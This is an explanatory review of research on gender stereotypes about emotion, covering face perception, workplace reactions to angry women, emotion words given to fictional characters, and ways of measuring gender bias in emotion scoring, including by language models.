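The bias was about 12 percentage points when the two faces had the same expression and 23 when their expressions differed. Zhu and colleagues attribute the first figure to automatic processing and most of the increase to a separate "controlled" process. That label seems inaccurate, because mixing up two faces seen for a quarter of a second does not seem deliberate. The male and female faces also differed in shape, so the experiment shows how often people make the error but not whether beliefs about gender or the facial features cause it.

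Facial shape and more abstract ideas about gender identity probably both influence what emotion people see in a face. This is the conclusion of *Is Emotion Perception Altered by Gaze Direction Gender Appearance and Gender Identity* (van der Wel, 2024), in which viewers saw transgender male faces as angrier and less fearful than cisgender male faces, with the opposite result for female faces.

People can also infer sex from emotion. Hess and colleagues (2009) showed participants androgynous faces, and the participants tended to label the angry ones male and the happy or fearful ones female. Zhu's students did not make this error, probably because the sex of each face was clear.

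### What anger costs women at work

*Can an angry woman get ahead?* (Brescoll and Uhlmann, 2008) provides the best-known evidence that these judgements have consequences. Across three studies, both male and female participants gave angry professional women lower status than angry professional men. Women lost status for expressing anger whether they were trainees or chief executives. Participants also awarded angry women lower salaries and, according to Brescoll's later review, justified this by saying that the women were out of control.

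Brescoll and Uhlmann's participants also attributed women's anger to character and men's to circumstances, but the difference disappeared when they were given an external reason for the anger. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau's students still made the distinction even though every face came with a reason. Perhaps people use such information when they have time to evaluate a colleague, but not when they make a snap judgement about a face.

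The penalty itself failed to appear in a later attempt to reproduce it. McCormick-Huhn and Shields (2021), in *Favorable Evaluations of Black and White Women's Workplace Anger*, ran four studies with 1,095 participants in 2018. The participants read an illustrated story about an employee who learns that a project has gone to someone else and complains angrily on the phone. These are the average ratings from the first study, on scales from 1 to 7 except for salary:

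| Judgement of the angry employee | White woman | White man |
|---|---|---|
| This kind of emotion was appropriate | 5.15 | 4.81 |
| This much emotion was appropriate | 4.89 | 4.53 |
| The person is emotional by nature | 3.83 | 4.12 |
| The person deserves status | 4.14 | 3.78 |
| Salary | $58,318 | $56,724 |

Every difference favoured the woman, and all except the salary difference were statistically significant. A second sample of older, more experienced workers gave similar results, as did two further studies that compared Black women with White men.

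McCormick-Huhn and Shields suspected that the #MeToo movement, which had filled the news with accounts of sexual harassment and women's justified anger, explained why the angry woman was judged more favorably than the man. Some of the results fit this explanation. Participants who followed the news closely rated the woman as less emotional by nature than the man, while those who followed it least rated the two almost the same. But if #MeToo had only masked the old penalty for angry women, the penalty should have remained among people who paid little attention to the news, and it did not. The story participants read may also have mattered, because it showed what had provoked the employee. Brescoll and Uhlmann had already found that a visible reason for a woman's anger removes the tendency to blame her character, although this would not explain why she was judged more favorably than the man.

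Other research suggests that the penalty persists. PsyPost's *Women face backlash when expressing anger about gender inequality* describes two studies in which 481 participants read a fictional newspaper article about a female political candidate who discussed inequality with or without anger. They judged her more harshly when she was angry. However, the studies compared an angry woman only with a calm one, so they cannot show that an angry man would have been judged less harshly.

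Studies disagree about how race affects these judgments. *Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?* describes a 2012 experiment in which White women lost status for being dominant and Black women did not. Later research reached conflicting conclusions, including that Black women face the largest penalty. Overall, the evidence suggests that observers sometimes punish women's anger, but that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the period, what provoked the anger and who the woman is.

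McCormick-Huhn and Shields also tested what happens when someone dismisses a person's anger. In some versions of the story, a colleague says the employee is being oversensitive. Among the students in the first study, this had no significant effect on any rating, and it did not hurt the woman's ratings more than the man's. In the second sample, it lowered only the rating of whether the kind of emotion was appropriate, by about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. In the fourth study, a supportive remark raised the ratings of appropriateness by a third to half a point. Readers had seen the provocation themselves, so they may have relied less on the colleague's opinion. A dismissive remark might do more damage in a real argument, where bystanders often know less.

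### When a leader shows no emotion

Brescoll argues that the stereotype can harm women leaders even when they show no emotion. In one series of experiments, Brescoll described a leader's decision and did not mention emotion. Participants inferred that emotion had driven the decision if the leader was a woman but not if the leader was a man. They then judged the woman's decision to be worse than the man's identical one and were less willing to hire her. This finding is more troubling than those on anger, because a woman can't avoid the inference by staying calm.

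The stereotype also affects how people judge successful women. When Heilman and colleagues (1995) asked participants to rate the traits of successful managers, the participants credited the women with the same traits as the men, except for those related to emotional stability and rationality. Shields and MacDowell's analysis of the televised 1984 vice-presidential debate similarly found that Geraldine Ferraro expressed less emotion than George H. W. Bush, yet the media referred to her emotions significantly more often.

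### What the stereotype costs men

Men face simpler expectations at work because observers seldom penalise them for hiding their feelings. Observers even reward what Shields calls "passionate restraint", in which a man visibly feels something but holds it in, for example with a moist eye rather than tears. In an experiment by Hess and colleagues (2015), men who showed sadness or anger with restraint seemed more intelligent than men who expressed it openly, while restraint made women seem less intelligent.

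The stereotype also harms men who are sad or afraid. Brescoll and Uhlmann's participants gave sad men lower status than angry men, but there was no comparison with men who showed no emotion, so anger may have raised men's status rather than sadness lowering it. According to Brescoll's review, people stigmatise fear, distress and shame in men because these emotions suggest weakness. People may also misread a frightened man, as Zhu's students did. If they think he is angry, they may keep their distance when he needs help.

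The habit of restraint can also cause trouble at home, where closeness depends on showing worry and vulnerability. Brescoll describes men in intimate relationships as facing much the same dilemma as women leaders over which emotions to show and how much. But a partner may still interpret a man's silence favorably. In a study of married couples by Gaelick and colleagues (1985), cited by Adams and colleagues, wives interpreted a husband's blank expression during a dispute as a sign of love, while husbands interpreted a wife's failure to smile as hostility.

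## How does the stereotype appear in books, films and online writing?

Differences in emotion between fictional women and men come from writers' choices about what characters feel and how openly they show it, and those choices may reflect real behaviour as well as a stereotype. Researchers have measured these differences in corpora, which are large collections of text, made up of novels, film scripts or amateur stories. Writers usually give female characters more emotion than male characters, but in some corpora the gap in total emotion is tiny, and the gaps for particular emotions such as fear are much larger.

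### Women as writers and women as characters

*Gender Differences in Language Use* (2008) examines how women and men use language, rather than how writers portray women. It draws on more than 14,000 text files from 70 studies. Women used more words about psychological and social processes, while men referred more to the properties of objects and to impersonal topics. Most of the differences were small, with a *d* of 0.20 or less. The differences seemed larger when the task left people freer to choose their words.

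None of this shows that the texts contain the stereotype. A woman's diary may contain many emotion words, but they mostly describe the diarist. By contrast, a novel by a man in which every woman weeps and no man does would contain the stereotype. Likewise, asking a language model to write as a woman is a different task from asking it to write about one.

### Counting the words attached to a character

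Most studies of characters start by working out which words describe which characters. A program called a dependency parser analyses the grammar of each sentence. In "she ruined him utterly", an example from Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein's *Shirtless and Dangerous* (2016), the parser identifies "she" as the subject of "ruined". The researchers' software then reduces the verb to its basic form, so that "ruined" and "ruins" count as the same word, and adds one to the women's tally for that verb. It counts adjectives in a similar way, adding "upset" in "the upset mother" to the women's tally and "deranged" in "he was deranged" to the men's.

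Raw tallies can mislead, because most fiction mentions men more often. Suppose a corpus contains a million verbs with "he" as the subject and half a million with "she", and "sob" occurs 300 times with each. The tallies are equal, but "sob" makes up 3 of every 10,000 verbs with "he" and 6 of every 10,000 with "she", so it is twice as likely with "she". Researchers often report this kind of ratio as "odds", and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

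A simpler version of the method ignores grammar and records the word straight after "he" or "she". It is quick, but it misses the verb in "she quietly sobbed". A more elaborate version links all the names and pronouns that refer to one person. Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018), in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, used a program that recognises "Elizabeth" and "Elizabeth Bennet" as the same character. They had to leave out first-person narrators because "I" does not indicate gender.

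### Measuring associations with word embeddings

Another method uses word embeddings instead of grammar. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, which give it a position in space, like coordinates. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) explain that a program learns these numbers by predicting words from the words around them in a large corpus. The method is based on the assumption that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. "Doctor" and "nurse" end up near each other because both often appear with words like "hospital" and "patient". If "weep" tends to appear with the same words as "woman", those two will also end up close together.

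Researchers commonly measure closeness by the angle between two words, as seen from the origin of the space. With only two coordinates per word, the formula is:

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Suppose "woman" is at (4, 3), "man" at (3, 4) and "weep" at (5, 0). All three are 5 units from the origin. The similarity between "weep" and "woman" is (5 × 4 + 0 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.8, and between "weep" and "man" it is (5 × 3 + 0 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.6. Subtracting the second from the first gives an association with women of 0.2. The table adds two more invented words:

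| Word | Position | Similarity to "woman" | Similarity to "man" | Association with women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weep | (5, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| read | (5, 5) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| shout | (0, 5) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and researchers usually average over several words for each sex, such as "she", "her" and "mother".

Charlesworth and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, applied word embeddings to more than 65 million words of children's and adults' conversations, books, films and television. They found gender stereotypes consistently across these sources, in chosen themes, such as associating men with work and women with home, and in lists of more than 600 personality traits and 300 occupations. However, the overall result for traits doesn't show how strongly emotion is associated with women.

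Embeddings also do not record who does what. The sentence "the man wept when the woman left" brings "wept" closer to both "man" and "woman", although only the man is crying. Counts that use grammar to identify who is crying are therefore better evidence of how much emotion writers give their characters.

### How much emotion female characters get

In French novels, emotion verbs appear with a larger share of female characters than male characters. *Gender Bias in French Literature* (Vianne, Dupont and Barré, 2023) covers 29,490 leading characters from 2,942 novels published between 1811 and 2020. On average, each verb on its list of emotion verbs appeared with 12.26% of the women and 9.11% of the men, a relative difference of about a third. *Aimer* (to love) appeared at least once with 44% of the women and 25% of the men. *Pleurer* (to cry) was the verb most skewed towards women.

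Action verbs were slightly more common among the men, at 3.67% against 3.45%, so the difference cannot be explained by the women having more written about them, which would give them more verbs of every kind. A better criticism is that the list is loose, since it includes verbs such as "want", "doubt" and "hesitate". The software also assigned the wrong gender to about 9% of characters, but random mistakes would tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

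In amateur fiction, the difference in total emotion almost disappears. Fast and colleagues analysed 1.8 billion words from about 600,000 stories on Wattpad, a website where people share their own writing. They paid workers to judge how strongly each of the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives related to categories such as "emotional", "afraid" and "angry". Words in the "emotional" category were only 1.03 times as common for female characters as for male ones. This difference is statistically significant because the corpus is so large, but it is too small for readers to notice.

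Which sex was more emotional also depended on genre. Male characters were more emotional than female characters in six of the twenty genres: science fiction, historical fiction, adventure, action, spiritual stories and fan fiction (stories by fans about existing characters or celebrities). Those six contain about 39% of the stories, mostly because fan fiction is so popular. Fast and colleagues noticed that strong emotions in action, adventure and science fiction tend to come during and after physical fights, and men do most of the fighting.

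The French figure of 1.35 and the Wattpad figure of 1.03 measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that French novelists are more biased. Over half of the French novels also date from the nineteenth century, when fiction differentiated men and women more sharply, at least in English.

These ratios describe how emotional a character is relative to how often the character appears. Fiction may still contain more emotional men than emotional women, because it contains more men. Wattpad stories use 1.24 male pronouns for every female one, which outweighs a ratio of 1.03. *The grammar of gender* (2023) found a wider imbalance in 6.2 million clauses with "he" or "she" as the subject, taken from American English from 1820 to 2019. "He" was about five times as common as "she" until 1950, and is still about twice as common. A language model learns what tends to follow "she", so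 the relative figure, not the absolute one, should shape how it describes a woman.

### Which emotions go to women and which to men

The Wattpad stories differ far more in the kind of emotion than in the amount:

| Category of words | More common for | Ratio | Genres with the opposite pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid | Women | 1.46 | None |
| Hysterical | Women | 1.25 | None |
| Emotional | Women | 1.03 | Six |
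| Angry | Men | 1.05 | Three |

The stereotype is clearest in descriptions of fear. Female characters were 2.3 times as likely as male ones to be "frightened" and 4.8 times as likely to "shriek", and fear words overall were used more for female characters in every genre.

Anger is split much more evenly between the sexes than the stereotype suggests. Women were the angrier sex in fantasy, teen fiction and "chick lit", which together make up about a fifth of the stories. The sexes differ more in how they show anger. Men growl, snarl and bellow, while women huff, stomp and storm. Fast and colleagues comment that the men's verbs have a darker connotation. Huffing suggests that the anger is petty, so a writer can make a woman angry as often as a man and still make her anger seem less serious. Hostile feelings are not always attributed to men in French fiction either, where *haïr* (to hate) was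 associated more with women.

Crying is the behaviour most consistently associated with female characters. *She Giggles, He Gallops* (Samora, Thomas and Anderson, 2017) examined the stage directions in 1,966 film scripts, most from 1990 or later. "Snuggle", "giggle", "squeal" and "sob" were among the words most likely to follow "she" rather than "he", while "shoot", "howl" and "kill" were among those most likely to follow "he". The Mary Sue's *Men Grin and Women Scream* reports a similar count by Ben Blatt, who used 300 books split equally among twentieth-century classics, recent bestsellers and recent prize-winners. The five verbs most strongly associated with women were "shivered", "wept", "murmured", "screamed" and "married", and the five for men were "muttered", "grinned", "shouted", "chuckled" and "killed".

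Fiction often uses different verbs for men's and women's amusement. Underwood and colleagues traced this habit to the middle of the twentieth century, when fictional women smiled and laughed while men grinned and chuckled. "Smile" and "laugh" seem to have become feminine first, and the masculine alternatives came later. A count that included "smile" but left out "grin" would therefore understate how cheerful male characters are.

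A character's happiness also depends on who else is in the scene. *The Cinderella Complex* (2018) used word embeddings to score how happy words are, and tested how a character's score changed when a character of the other sex was present. In 7,226 books, 6,087 film synopses and 1,109 film scripts, scores always rose more for women. The title refers to the idea that women depend on men for a happy life, and the paper interprets the result as a stereotype of female incompetence.

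That interpretation goes beyond the evidence. When a man and a woman share a scene, much of the surrounding text is about both of them. If the scores come from that text, a larger rise for women could mainly mean that women's scenes without men are gloomier than men's scenes without women. Writers might be punishing heroines for being alone, or they might be writing romances, which tend to begin with an unhappy woman and end with her in a couple.

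### How the pattern has changed since the nineteenth century

Jockers and Kirilloff (2016), in *Understanding Gender and Character Agency in the 19th Century Novel*, used a dependency parser to pair verbs with male and female pronouns. They could predict a pronoun's gender from its verb with 89% accuracy. In a simpler count of Jane Austen's six completed novels, from *Gender Roles with Text Mining and N-grams* on the blog data science ish, the verbs that lean most towards women include "remember", "read", "feel", "long", "dare" and "cry". Those that lean towards men include "stop", "take", "reply", "marry" and "know".

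Some novels break the pattern. In *Jane Eyre*, the best-known example, female pronouns go with many active verbs that have little to do with feeling. Jane narrates the novel and usually appears as "I", so counts of "he" and "she" mostly describe the people around her rather than the strong-willed heroine herself. *From a distance 'You might mistake her for a man'* (Kirilloff, Capuano and colleagues, 2018), a later study of such exceptions, compared the counts with a close reading of the novels. It concluded that a book can depart from the usual verbs without openly questioning the gender norms of its time, and that the book's effect depends partly on how it is narrated.

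The best evidence of change comes from Underwood and colleagues, who used 104,000 works of fiction, most of them from 1780 to 2007. They reasoned that if writers describe women and men very differently, a program should be able to tell a character's gender from the description alone. For each decade, they repeatedly drew 800 male and 800 female characters, each with about 54 words of description. They removed names and obvious giveaways such as "girlhood", then trained a statistical model on some characters and tested it on others.

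The model's accuracy peaked at about 76% in the mid-nineteenth century and fell to about 66% by the early twenty-first. Guessing would be right half the time, so the model's advantage over guessing shrank from about 26 points to 16. Underwood and colleagues found that their software was no worse at identifying characters' gender in later books. The trend also held when they changed the model or the list of excluded words.

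Emotion was a large part of what changed. To find the words responsible, the researchers calculated how many more times each word occurred per 10,000 words describing women than per 10,000 describing men. In the nineteenth century, "felt", "heart", "tears" and "sighs" were more common in descriptions of women, as were less emotional words such as "mind" and "spirits". The differences then narrowed, and for a short time in the 1960s, "felt" was more common in descriptions of men. "Passion", sometimes a euphemism for lust, was one of the few words for inner life used more often in describing men.

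A narrowing gap could mean that men in fiction became more emotional or that writers used "felt" less for everyone, and this measure cannot separate the two. The literary historian Nancy Armstrong gives a reason to think that male characters did change. She argues that novels at first defined only women by their emotional natures, and that psychological depth became equally important for male characters towards the middle of the nineteenth century, with Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights* as her example.

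While descriptions of feelings became less useful for identifying a character's gender, physical descriptions became more useful until the 1970s. In *Enumerating Gendered Bodies In Two Centuries of English-Language Fiction*, Cheng trained similar models using only physical descriptions from around 15,000 novels. Their accuracy rose from about 76% at the start to about 83% in the 1970s, then fell to about 77% by the 2000s. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (2019) also found that positive adjectives for women are more often about their bodies than those for men.

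Cheng also explains why Jockers and Kirilloff reported a stable relationship between verbs and gender while Underwood and colleagues reported a weakening one. Some differences can grow while others shrink, so the result depends on which words and years researchers count. Jockers and Kirilloff studied only the nineteenth century, and most of the change came later.

The older pattern persists. The film scripts and Blatt's 300 books associated women with sobbing and weeping, and Wattpad stories associated women with fear. A language model's training text can also include many old novels, so their emotional heroines may influence its predictions along with more recent characters.

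### Whether the author's gender matters

Male authors distinguish somewhat more sharply between male and female characters than female authors do. When Underwood and colleagues analysed books by men and women separately, their models were on average 2.5% less accurate at identifying the gender of characters created by women. In books by men, only a quarter to a third of the words describing characters are about women, compared with nearly half in books by women. A lone woman in a Western or a detective story may have to represent her whole sex, which would encourage a stereotyped portrait.

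Stuhler (2024) found a similar difference in who acts on whom in 87,531 works of fiction from 1850 to 2010. In relationships between a man and a woman, the woman was more often the passive one, especially in books by men. That gap has shrunk since the nineteenth century but still exists. The gap is in action rather than emotion, although a character who is always acted on has more opportunities to react than to take the initiative.

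On Wattpad, women write frightened heroines and growling heroes about as readily as men do. Fast and colleagues tried to predict an author's gender from how often each story used sixteen categories of stereotyped words for male and for female characters. They succeeded 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Of the individual verbs and adjectives they compared, 94% were associated with characters of the same sex in stories by women as in stories by men.

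When male and female authors differ in how they write about emotion, the difference may be whether they describe inner feelings or the outward signs of them. Ms. Magazine's *Decoding Sex in the Humanities* (2019) describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that counted the verbs following "she" in novels. Male authors tended to use "cried", "replied", "answered", "laughed" or "murmured". Female authors were more likely to use verbs about a character's inner life. Underwood and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern, in which female authors were slightly more consistent in applying words such as "heart" and "soul" to female characters.

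In older novels, "she cried" often means only that she exclaimed something, and the other verbs on the men's list suggest that "cried" often introduced dialogue. Stage directions in film scripts are less ambiguous because they contain no speech. Only 15% of the writers of the scripts that Samora and colleagues studied were women. The researchers expect that fewer female characters would cry if women wrote half of all films. But female characters gasped and smiled more than male characters whether the writers were men or women.

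### Plots and readers

Counting words also leaves out the order of events. A heroine who weeps and then kills the witch has the same verbs as one who kills the witch and then weeps, but the first overcomes her fear and the second may regret what she did. *Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (2023) tries to capture this by extracting each character's gender and sequence of events from fairy tales. It found gender bias in both the events characters take part in and the order of those events. *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (2022) also compared sequences of events, and found women consistently portrayed as weak and men as powerful or brutal. This finding relates to emotion only indirectly, in that a weak character has more to fear.

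Following the stereotype is sometimes associated with lower ratings from readers. Fast and colleagues tested which categories of words were associated with above-average ratings on Wattpad, taking all the categories into account at once. More emotional female characters were associated with lower ratings (a coefficient of −0.44, where zero means no relationship), and more emotional male characters with slightly higher ones (0.12). But "hysterical" words, such as "dramatic" and "suicidal", were associated with higher ratings for both women (0.57) and men (0.59). Anger was too, more strongly for men. These results don't show that emotion caused the ratings, but they suggest that Wattpad's readers enjoy emotional outbursts from characters of either sex.

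## How can the emotion given to a character be measured?

A researcher, or more often a program, measures a character's emotion by finding the characters in a story, assigning sentences to each of them, and counting or classifying the emotion in those sentences. Each step introduces errors. Random errors tend to cancel out across thousands of stories, but errors that are more common for one sex can create a false difference between women and men or hide a real one.

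### Finding the characters and their sentences

BookNLP, a program for analysing novels, illustrates the first two steps. According to *Improving Quotation Attribution with Fictional Character Embeddings* (2024), it splits the text into words, picks out the names and groups those that refer to the same character. It then matches each pronoun to a character, and finally links each quotation to a speaker. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2026) reports that pronouns are the mentions BookNLP is most likely to get wrong. In "Anna told Maria that she was a coward", even a human reader can't be sure who "she" is.

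Researchers who study language models can avoid some of this difficulty because they choose the characters. *From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025) gives the model a man's name and a woman's name, and assigns a sentence to a character when that character is its grammatical subject. But the subject is not always the person with the feeling. In "Tom ignored Anna's tears", the subject is Tom, so Anna's tears count toward Tom's total. "Tears ran down Anna's face" has no character as its subject, so it counts toward neither total. If stories often describe women's emotions as men see them, this rule will understate how much emotion the stories give women.

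Dialogue causes a similar problem. When Tom says "You're furious", he is the speaker, but the fury is Anna's.

### Counting emotion words

The simplest way to measure the emotion in a character's sentences is with an emotion lexicon, a list of words marked with the emotions people associate with them. One of the most popular is the NRC (National Research Council of Canada) Emotion Lexicon. Mohammad and Turney (2013), in *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, built it by paying people online to report how strongly they associated each word with joy, sadness, anger, fear, trust, disgust, surprise and anticipation, and with positive and negative feeling. Before rating a word, workers had to pick the word closest to it in meaning, which helped to catch careless workers and those who didn't know the word.

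The lexicon has about 14,000 words, each with ten yes-or-no entries. According to *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), the workers judged about 25,000 word senses, and each word received the emotions of all its senses. To score a character, a program looks up every word in the character's sentences and counts the matches.

A word can be associated with an emotion without meaning it. In *Practical and Ethical Considerations*, Mohammad (2020) gives the example of "party", which people associate with joy. "Anna left the party" therefore adds a joy word to Anna's total, however she felt. Mohammad advises researchers to make claims about the use of emotion words rather than about feelings, and never to judge the emotion of a single sentence by its words.

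Some of the lexicon's entries are odd. *Hell Hath No Fury?* (Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson, 2021) found that it links "console" with sadness, even though the word can also mean a small table. It also links "woman" with anger, "aunt" with trust and "baby" with joy, which is a more serious problem for comparisons between the sexes. A heroine whom the narrator calls "the woman" could therefore seem angrier than one called by name, and a character who looks after a baby could seem more joyful than one who doesn't.

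Zad and colleagues also tested the lexicon on fairy-tale sentences whose emotion human readers had agreed on. A program using essentially the original entries found about 41% of the emotions, and about 47% of the labels it gave were correct. Correcting the entries raised these figures to about 44% and 55%. Such a program is too inaccurate to judge a single sentence but can be useful for large amounts of text. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) cites a finding that lexicon scores closely follow the true rise and fall of emotion when each score averages at least 100 pieces of text. A short story has far fewer sentences, so researchers need to pool many stories.

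### What a word count misses

Writers often show emotion through what a character does. In *An Analysis of Emotion Communication Channels in Fan Fiction*, Kim and Klinger (2019) had three graduate students mark non-verbal expressions of emotion in 19 fan fiction stories and one story by James Joyce. Of 1,966 instances of emotion, 652 (33%) involved a face, voice, gesture or other bodily sign. Some of these, such as "rolled his eyes" for anger, contained no word for a feeling.

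Bodily signs accompanied 148 of the 311 instances of anger (48%) and 28 of the 109 instances of sadness (26%). If other stories are similar, a word count could miss more anger than sadness, and so understate men's emotion in stories that follow the stereotype. This may not happen, because the lexicon includes some words for actions, such as "shout". The annotators also agreed only moderately about which signs were present.

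Negation and irony cause the opposite problem, where a word count registers emotion that isn't there. "She was not afraid" contains a fear word, so the character is scored as frightened. If a man looks at his flat tyre and says "Wonderful", the word is counted as joy.

A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to assign an emotion to a whole passage, can handle some of these cases. Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2025), in *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion*, say that classifiers, including language models, are more accurate than lexicons on single sentences. They consider lexicons good enough for comparing large collections of text, with the advantage that anyone can check which words produced a score.

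### Counts and rates

As with the tallies of verbs in fiction, even a perfect count of emotion words can mislead if one character appears more than the other. Suppose a story has a man and a woman with these invented figures:

| | Man | Woman | Man minus woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the character as subject | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Emotion words in those sentences | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| Emotion words per sentence | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

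The difference in the second row, called the emotion-word gap, is the number of emotion words tied to male characters minus the number tied to female characters. The gap is positive (+5) only because the man has more sentences, though the woman has more emotion words per sentence. A researcher could therefore find that the story reverses the stereotype or reproduces it, depending on whether they reported only the count or only the rate.

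The count shows how much of the story's emotional language goes to each character, but the rate is closer to what people mean by calling someone emotional. Wahle and colleagues recommend adjusting for text length when it varies, and the same reasoning applies to characters who get different amounts of text.

The result can also depend on whether emotion words are counted per sentence or per word. Suppose the man has 20 emotion words in 10 sentences averaging 12 words (120 words in total), and the woman has 15 in 6 sentences averaging 18 words (108 in total). She has more emotion words per sentence (2.5 against 2) because her sentences are longer, but he has more per 100 words (16.7 against 13.9). It is safest to report the count, the rate and the number of sentences or words behind them, so that readers can see whether the choice of measure changes which character appears more emotional.

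### Whether the instruments are themselves gendered

A program that measures emotion may treat women and men differently. The best-known early test is by Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They wrote 8,640 simple sentences, many of which differed only in the person, such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". They then ran them through 219 systems from a research competition, each of which scored one emotion, or how positive a text was, from 0 to 1. A fair system should give both sentences in a pair the same score, but most of the systems consistently scored one sex higher:

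| Emotion scored | Systems scoring women higher | Systems scoring men higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |

Kiritchenko and Mohammad say these results match common stereotypes, including that women are more emotional. However, people usually expect more anger from men and more fear from women, while most of the systems that showed a bias gave higher anger scores for women and higher fear scores for men. This may be partly because some sentences described a person who caused a feeling, as in "This man made me feel angry", so a higher fear score for men could reflect fear that men cause rather than fear they feel.

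The differences were usually small, averaging at most 0.03 in the systems with a consistent bias, though the largest for a single pair was 0.34. In systems without a significant bias, scores for paired sentences typically differed by more, about 0.04, but in both directions, so these systems were not necessarily fairer. Most of them did poorly at the competition's main task.

These systems are now old, and the sentences were artificial. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) used real posts from TalkLife, a social network where people share how they feel. Users choose a mood tag for each post, so the researchers could compare a program's answer with the writer's own. They analysed 1,711,514 posts from 2011 to 2019 by 146,883 women and men, with 16 tags such as "lonely", "furious" and "excited".

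The programs included classifiers, three word-list methods (one of them the NRC lexicon) and nine language models, among them Llama 3.1 (8B), Gemma 3 (12B), GPT-OSS (20B) and Qwen 3 (30B). The researchers reduced every answer to positive, negative or neutral and calculated two error rates. A valence error is when a program labels a negative post positive, or the reverse. A salience error is when it labels an emotional post neutral. Each rate excludes posts with the other kind of error, so if a program labels three sad posts and calls one positive, one neutral and one negative, both rates are 50%.

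Valence errors by the classifiers and word lists were significantly more common for men in all 18 combinations of program and positive or negative feeling. The same was true in 43 of 45 combinations of program and emotion and 115 of 144 of program and mood tag. Women's error rate was never significantly higher. The NRC lexicon seemed to label more of women's negative posts neutral, but this difference missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. All nine language models made more errors of both kinds on men's posts, though Smirnov and colleagues treat that result as exploratory because it was not part of their original plan.

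To see how much this could distort a comparison, they calculated how much more emotion a program would detect in a group of women than in an equally emotional group of men:

apparent difference = (1 − women's error rate) ÷ (1 − men's error rate) − 1

If the error rates were 20% for women and 25% for men, for example, the result would be 0.80 ÷ 0.75 − 1, or about 7%. In the actual data, it exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of program and mood tag and reached about 50% in the worst case. It averaged 24% for "excited" and 17% for "furious", but only 5% for "angry" and 4% for "annoyed". Some differences of this size could easily be mistaken for evidence that women are more emotional.

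Higher error rates for men do not prove that the programs treat the same words differently, because men may put less of their feeling into words, making it harder for any reader to identify. Smirnov and colleagues found some support for this in a separate set of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events. Human readers who weren't told the writer's sex guessed the emotion wrong 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. The older experiment is better evidence that a program responds to gender itself, because it changed only the person in the sentence.

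The TalkLife study also concerns people who write about themselves, so it applies most directly when a language model writes in the first person as a man or a woman. The bias may be smaller for characters in the third person, because a narrator who says "he was terrified" states a man's fear as plainly as a woman's, but the study did not test this.

### Two ways to check the result

One way to correct for a scoring program's gender bias is to swap the characters' genders and score the story again. The researcher changes the names, pronouns and words such as "husband", but keeps track of which character is which. Suppose the true scores are 20 for the man and 25 for the woman, and the program adds 2 points to any character who appears to be a woman. In the original story, the man gets 20 and the woman 27, so the gap (his score minus hers) is −7. After the swap, the original man gets 22 and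 the original woman 25, a gap of −3. The average of the two gaps is the true gap, −5, and half the difference between them is the program's bias, 2.

Swapping works this neatly only if the program's bias is constant. It also requires care, since "her" sometimes becomes "him" and sometimes "his", and a pregnancy no longer makes sense after the swap. If the gap remains, as it did when Xu and Wang swapped the characters in their models' stories, names and pronouns are probably not its only cause. But swapping doesn't change the rest of the text, so if the lexicon links "baby" with joy, whichever character holds the baby will still be credited with an extra joy word.

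The other remedy is to use human raters who cannot see the characters' gender. The researcher replaces names with labels such as "Person A", and "he" and "she" with "they", then asks people how much emotion each character feels or shows. Raters can recognise irony, negation and body language such as slumped shoulders. Hiding the gender also makes it harder for them to apply the stereotype, as students did with the baby called David or Dana. However, raters may still guess the gender from other details, and using them is slow and expensive. Kim and Klinger's annotators disagreed a good deal about how characters express emotion, so each story needs several raters. A practical compromise is to score all the stories automatically and have people check a random sample.

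### Compared with what?

Once researchers have found a reliable difference between women and men, they need something to compare it with. The first possible reference point is equality, meaning that women and men get the same amount of each emotion. A model can depart from equality by reproducing the stereotype or by reversing it. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, use this standard for models that infer emotion from image captions, but stress that it is a measurement tool, not a claim about how people behave. Equality is simple and needs no other data, but a model that accurately portrayed a real difference would count as biased.

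The second reference point is human writing, which shows whether a model amplifies the stereotype or only reproduces it. *The Emotion Dynamics of Literary Novels* (2024) found that female characters' language was slightly more pleasant than male characters' (0.68 against 0.66), while male characters' language was slightly more intense (0.39 against 0.37). To test fairly whether a model widens these gaps, a researcher would need to score its characters with the same method, in stories of the same genre. Even if the gaps are the same size, the model may be reproducing human writers' stereotypes.

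Whether a model amplifies the stereotype can depend on which human stories it is compared with. A model that used emotion words 1.10 times as often for women as for men would reproduce the stereotype by the standard of equality. It would also amplify the stereotype compared with the Wattpad stories, where the ratio was 1.03, but not compared with the French novels, where it was about 1.35. This example is only illustrative, because the ratios did not all come from the same word list. A model that made men slightly more emotional than women in science fiction would reverse the stereotype by the standard of equality, but would match Wattpad's human authors in that genre.

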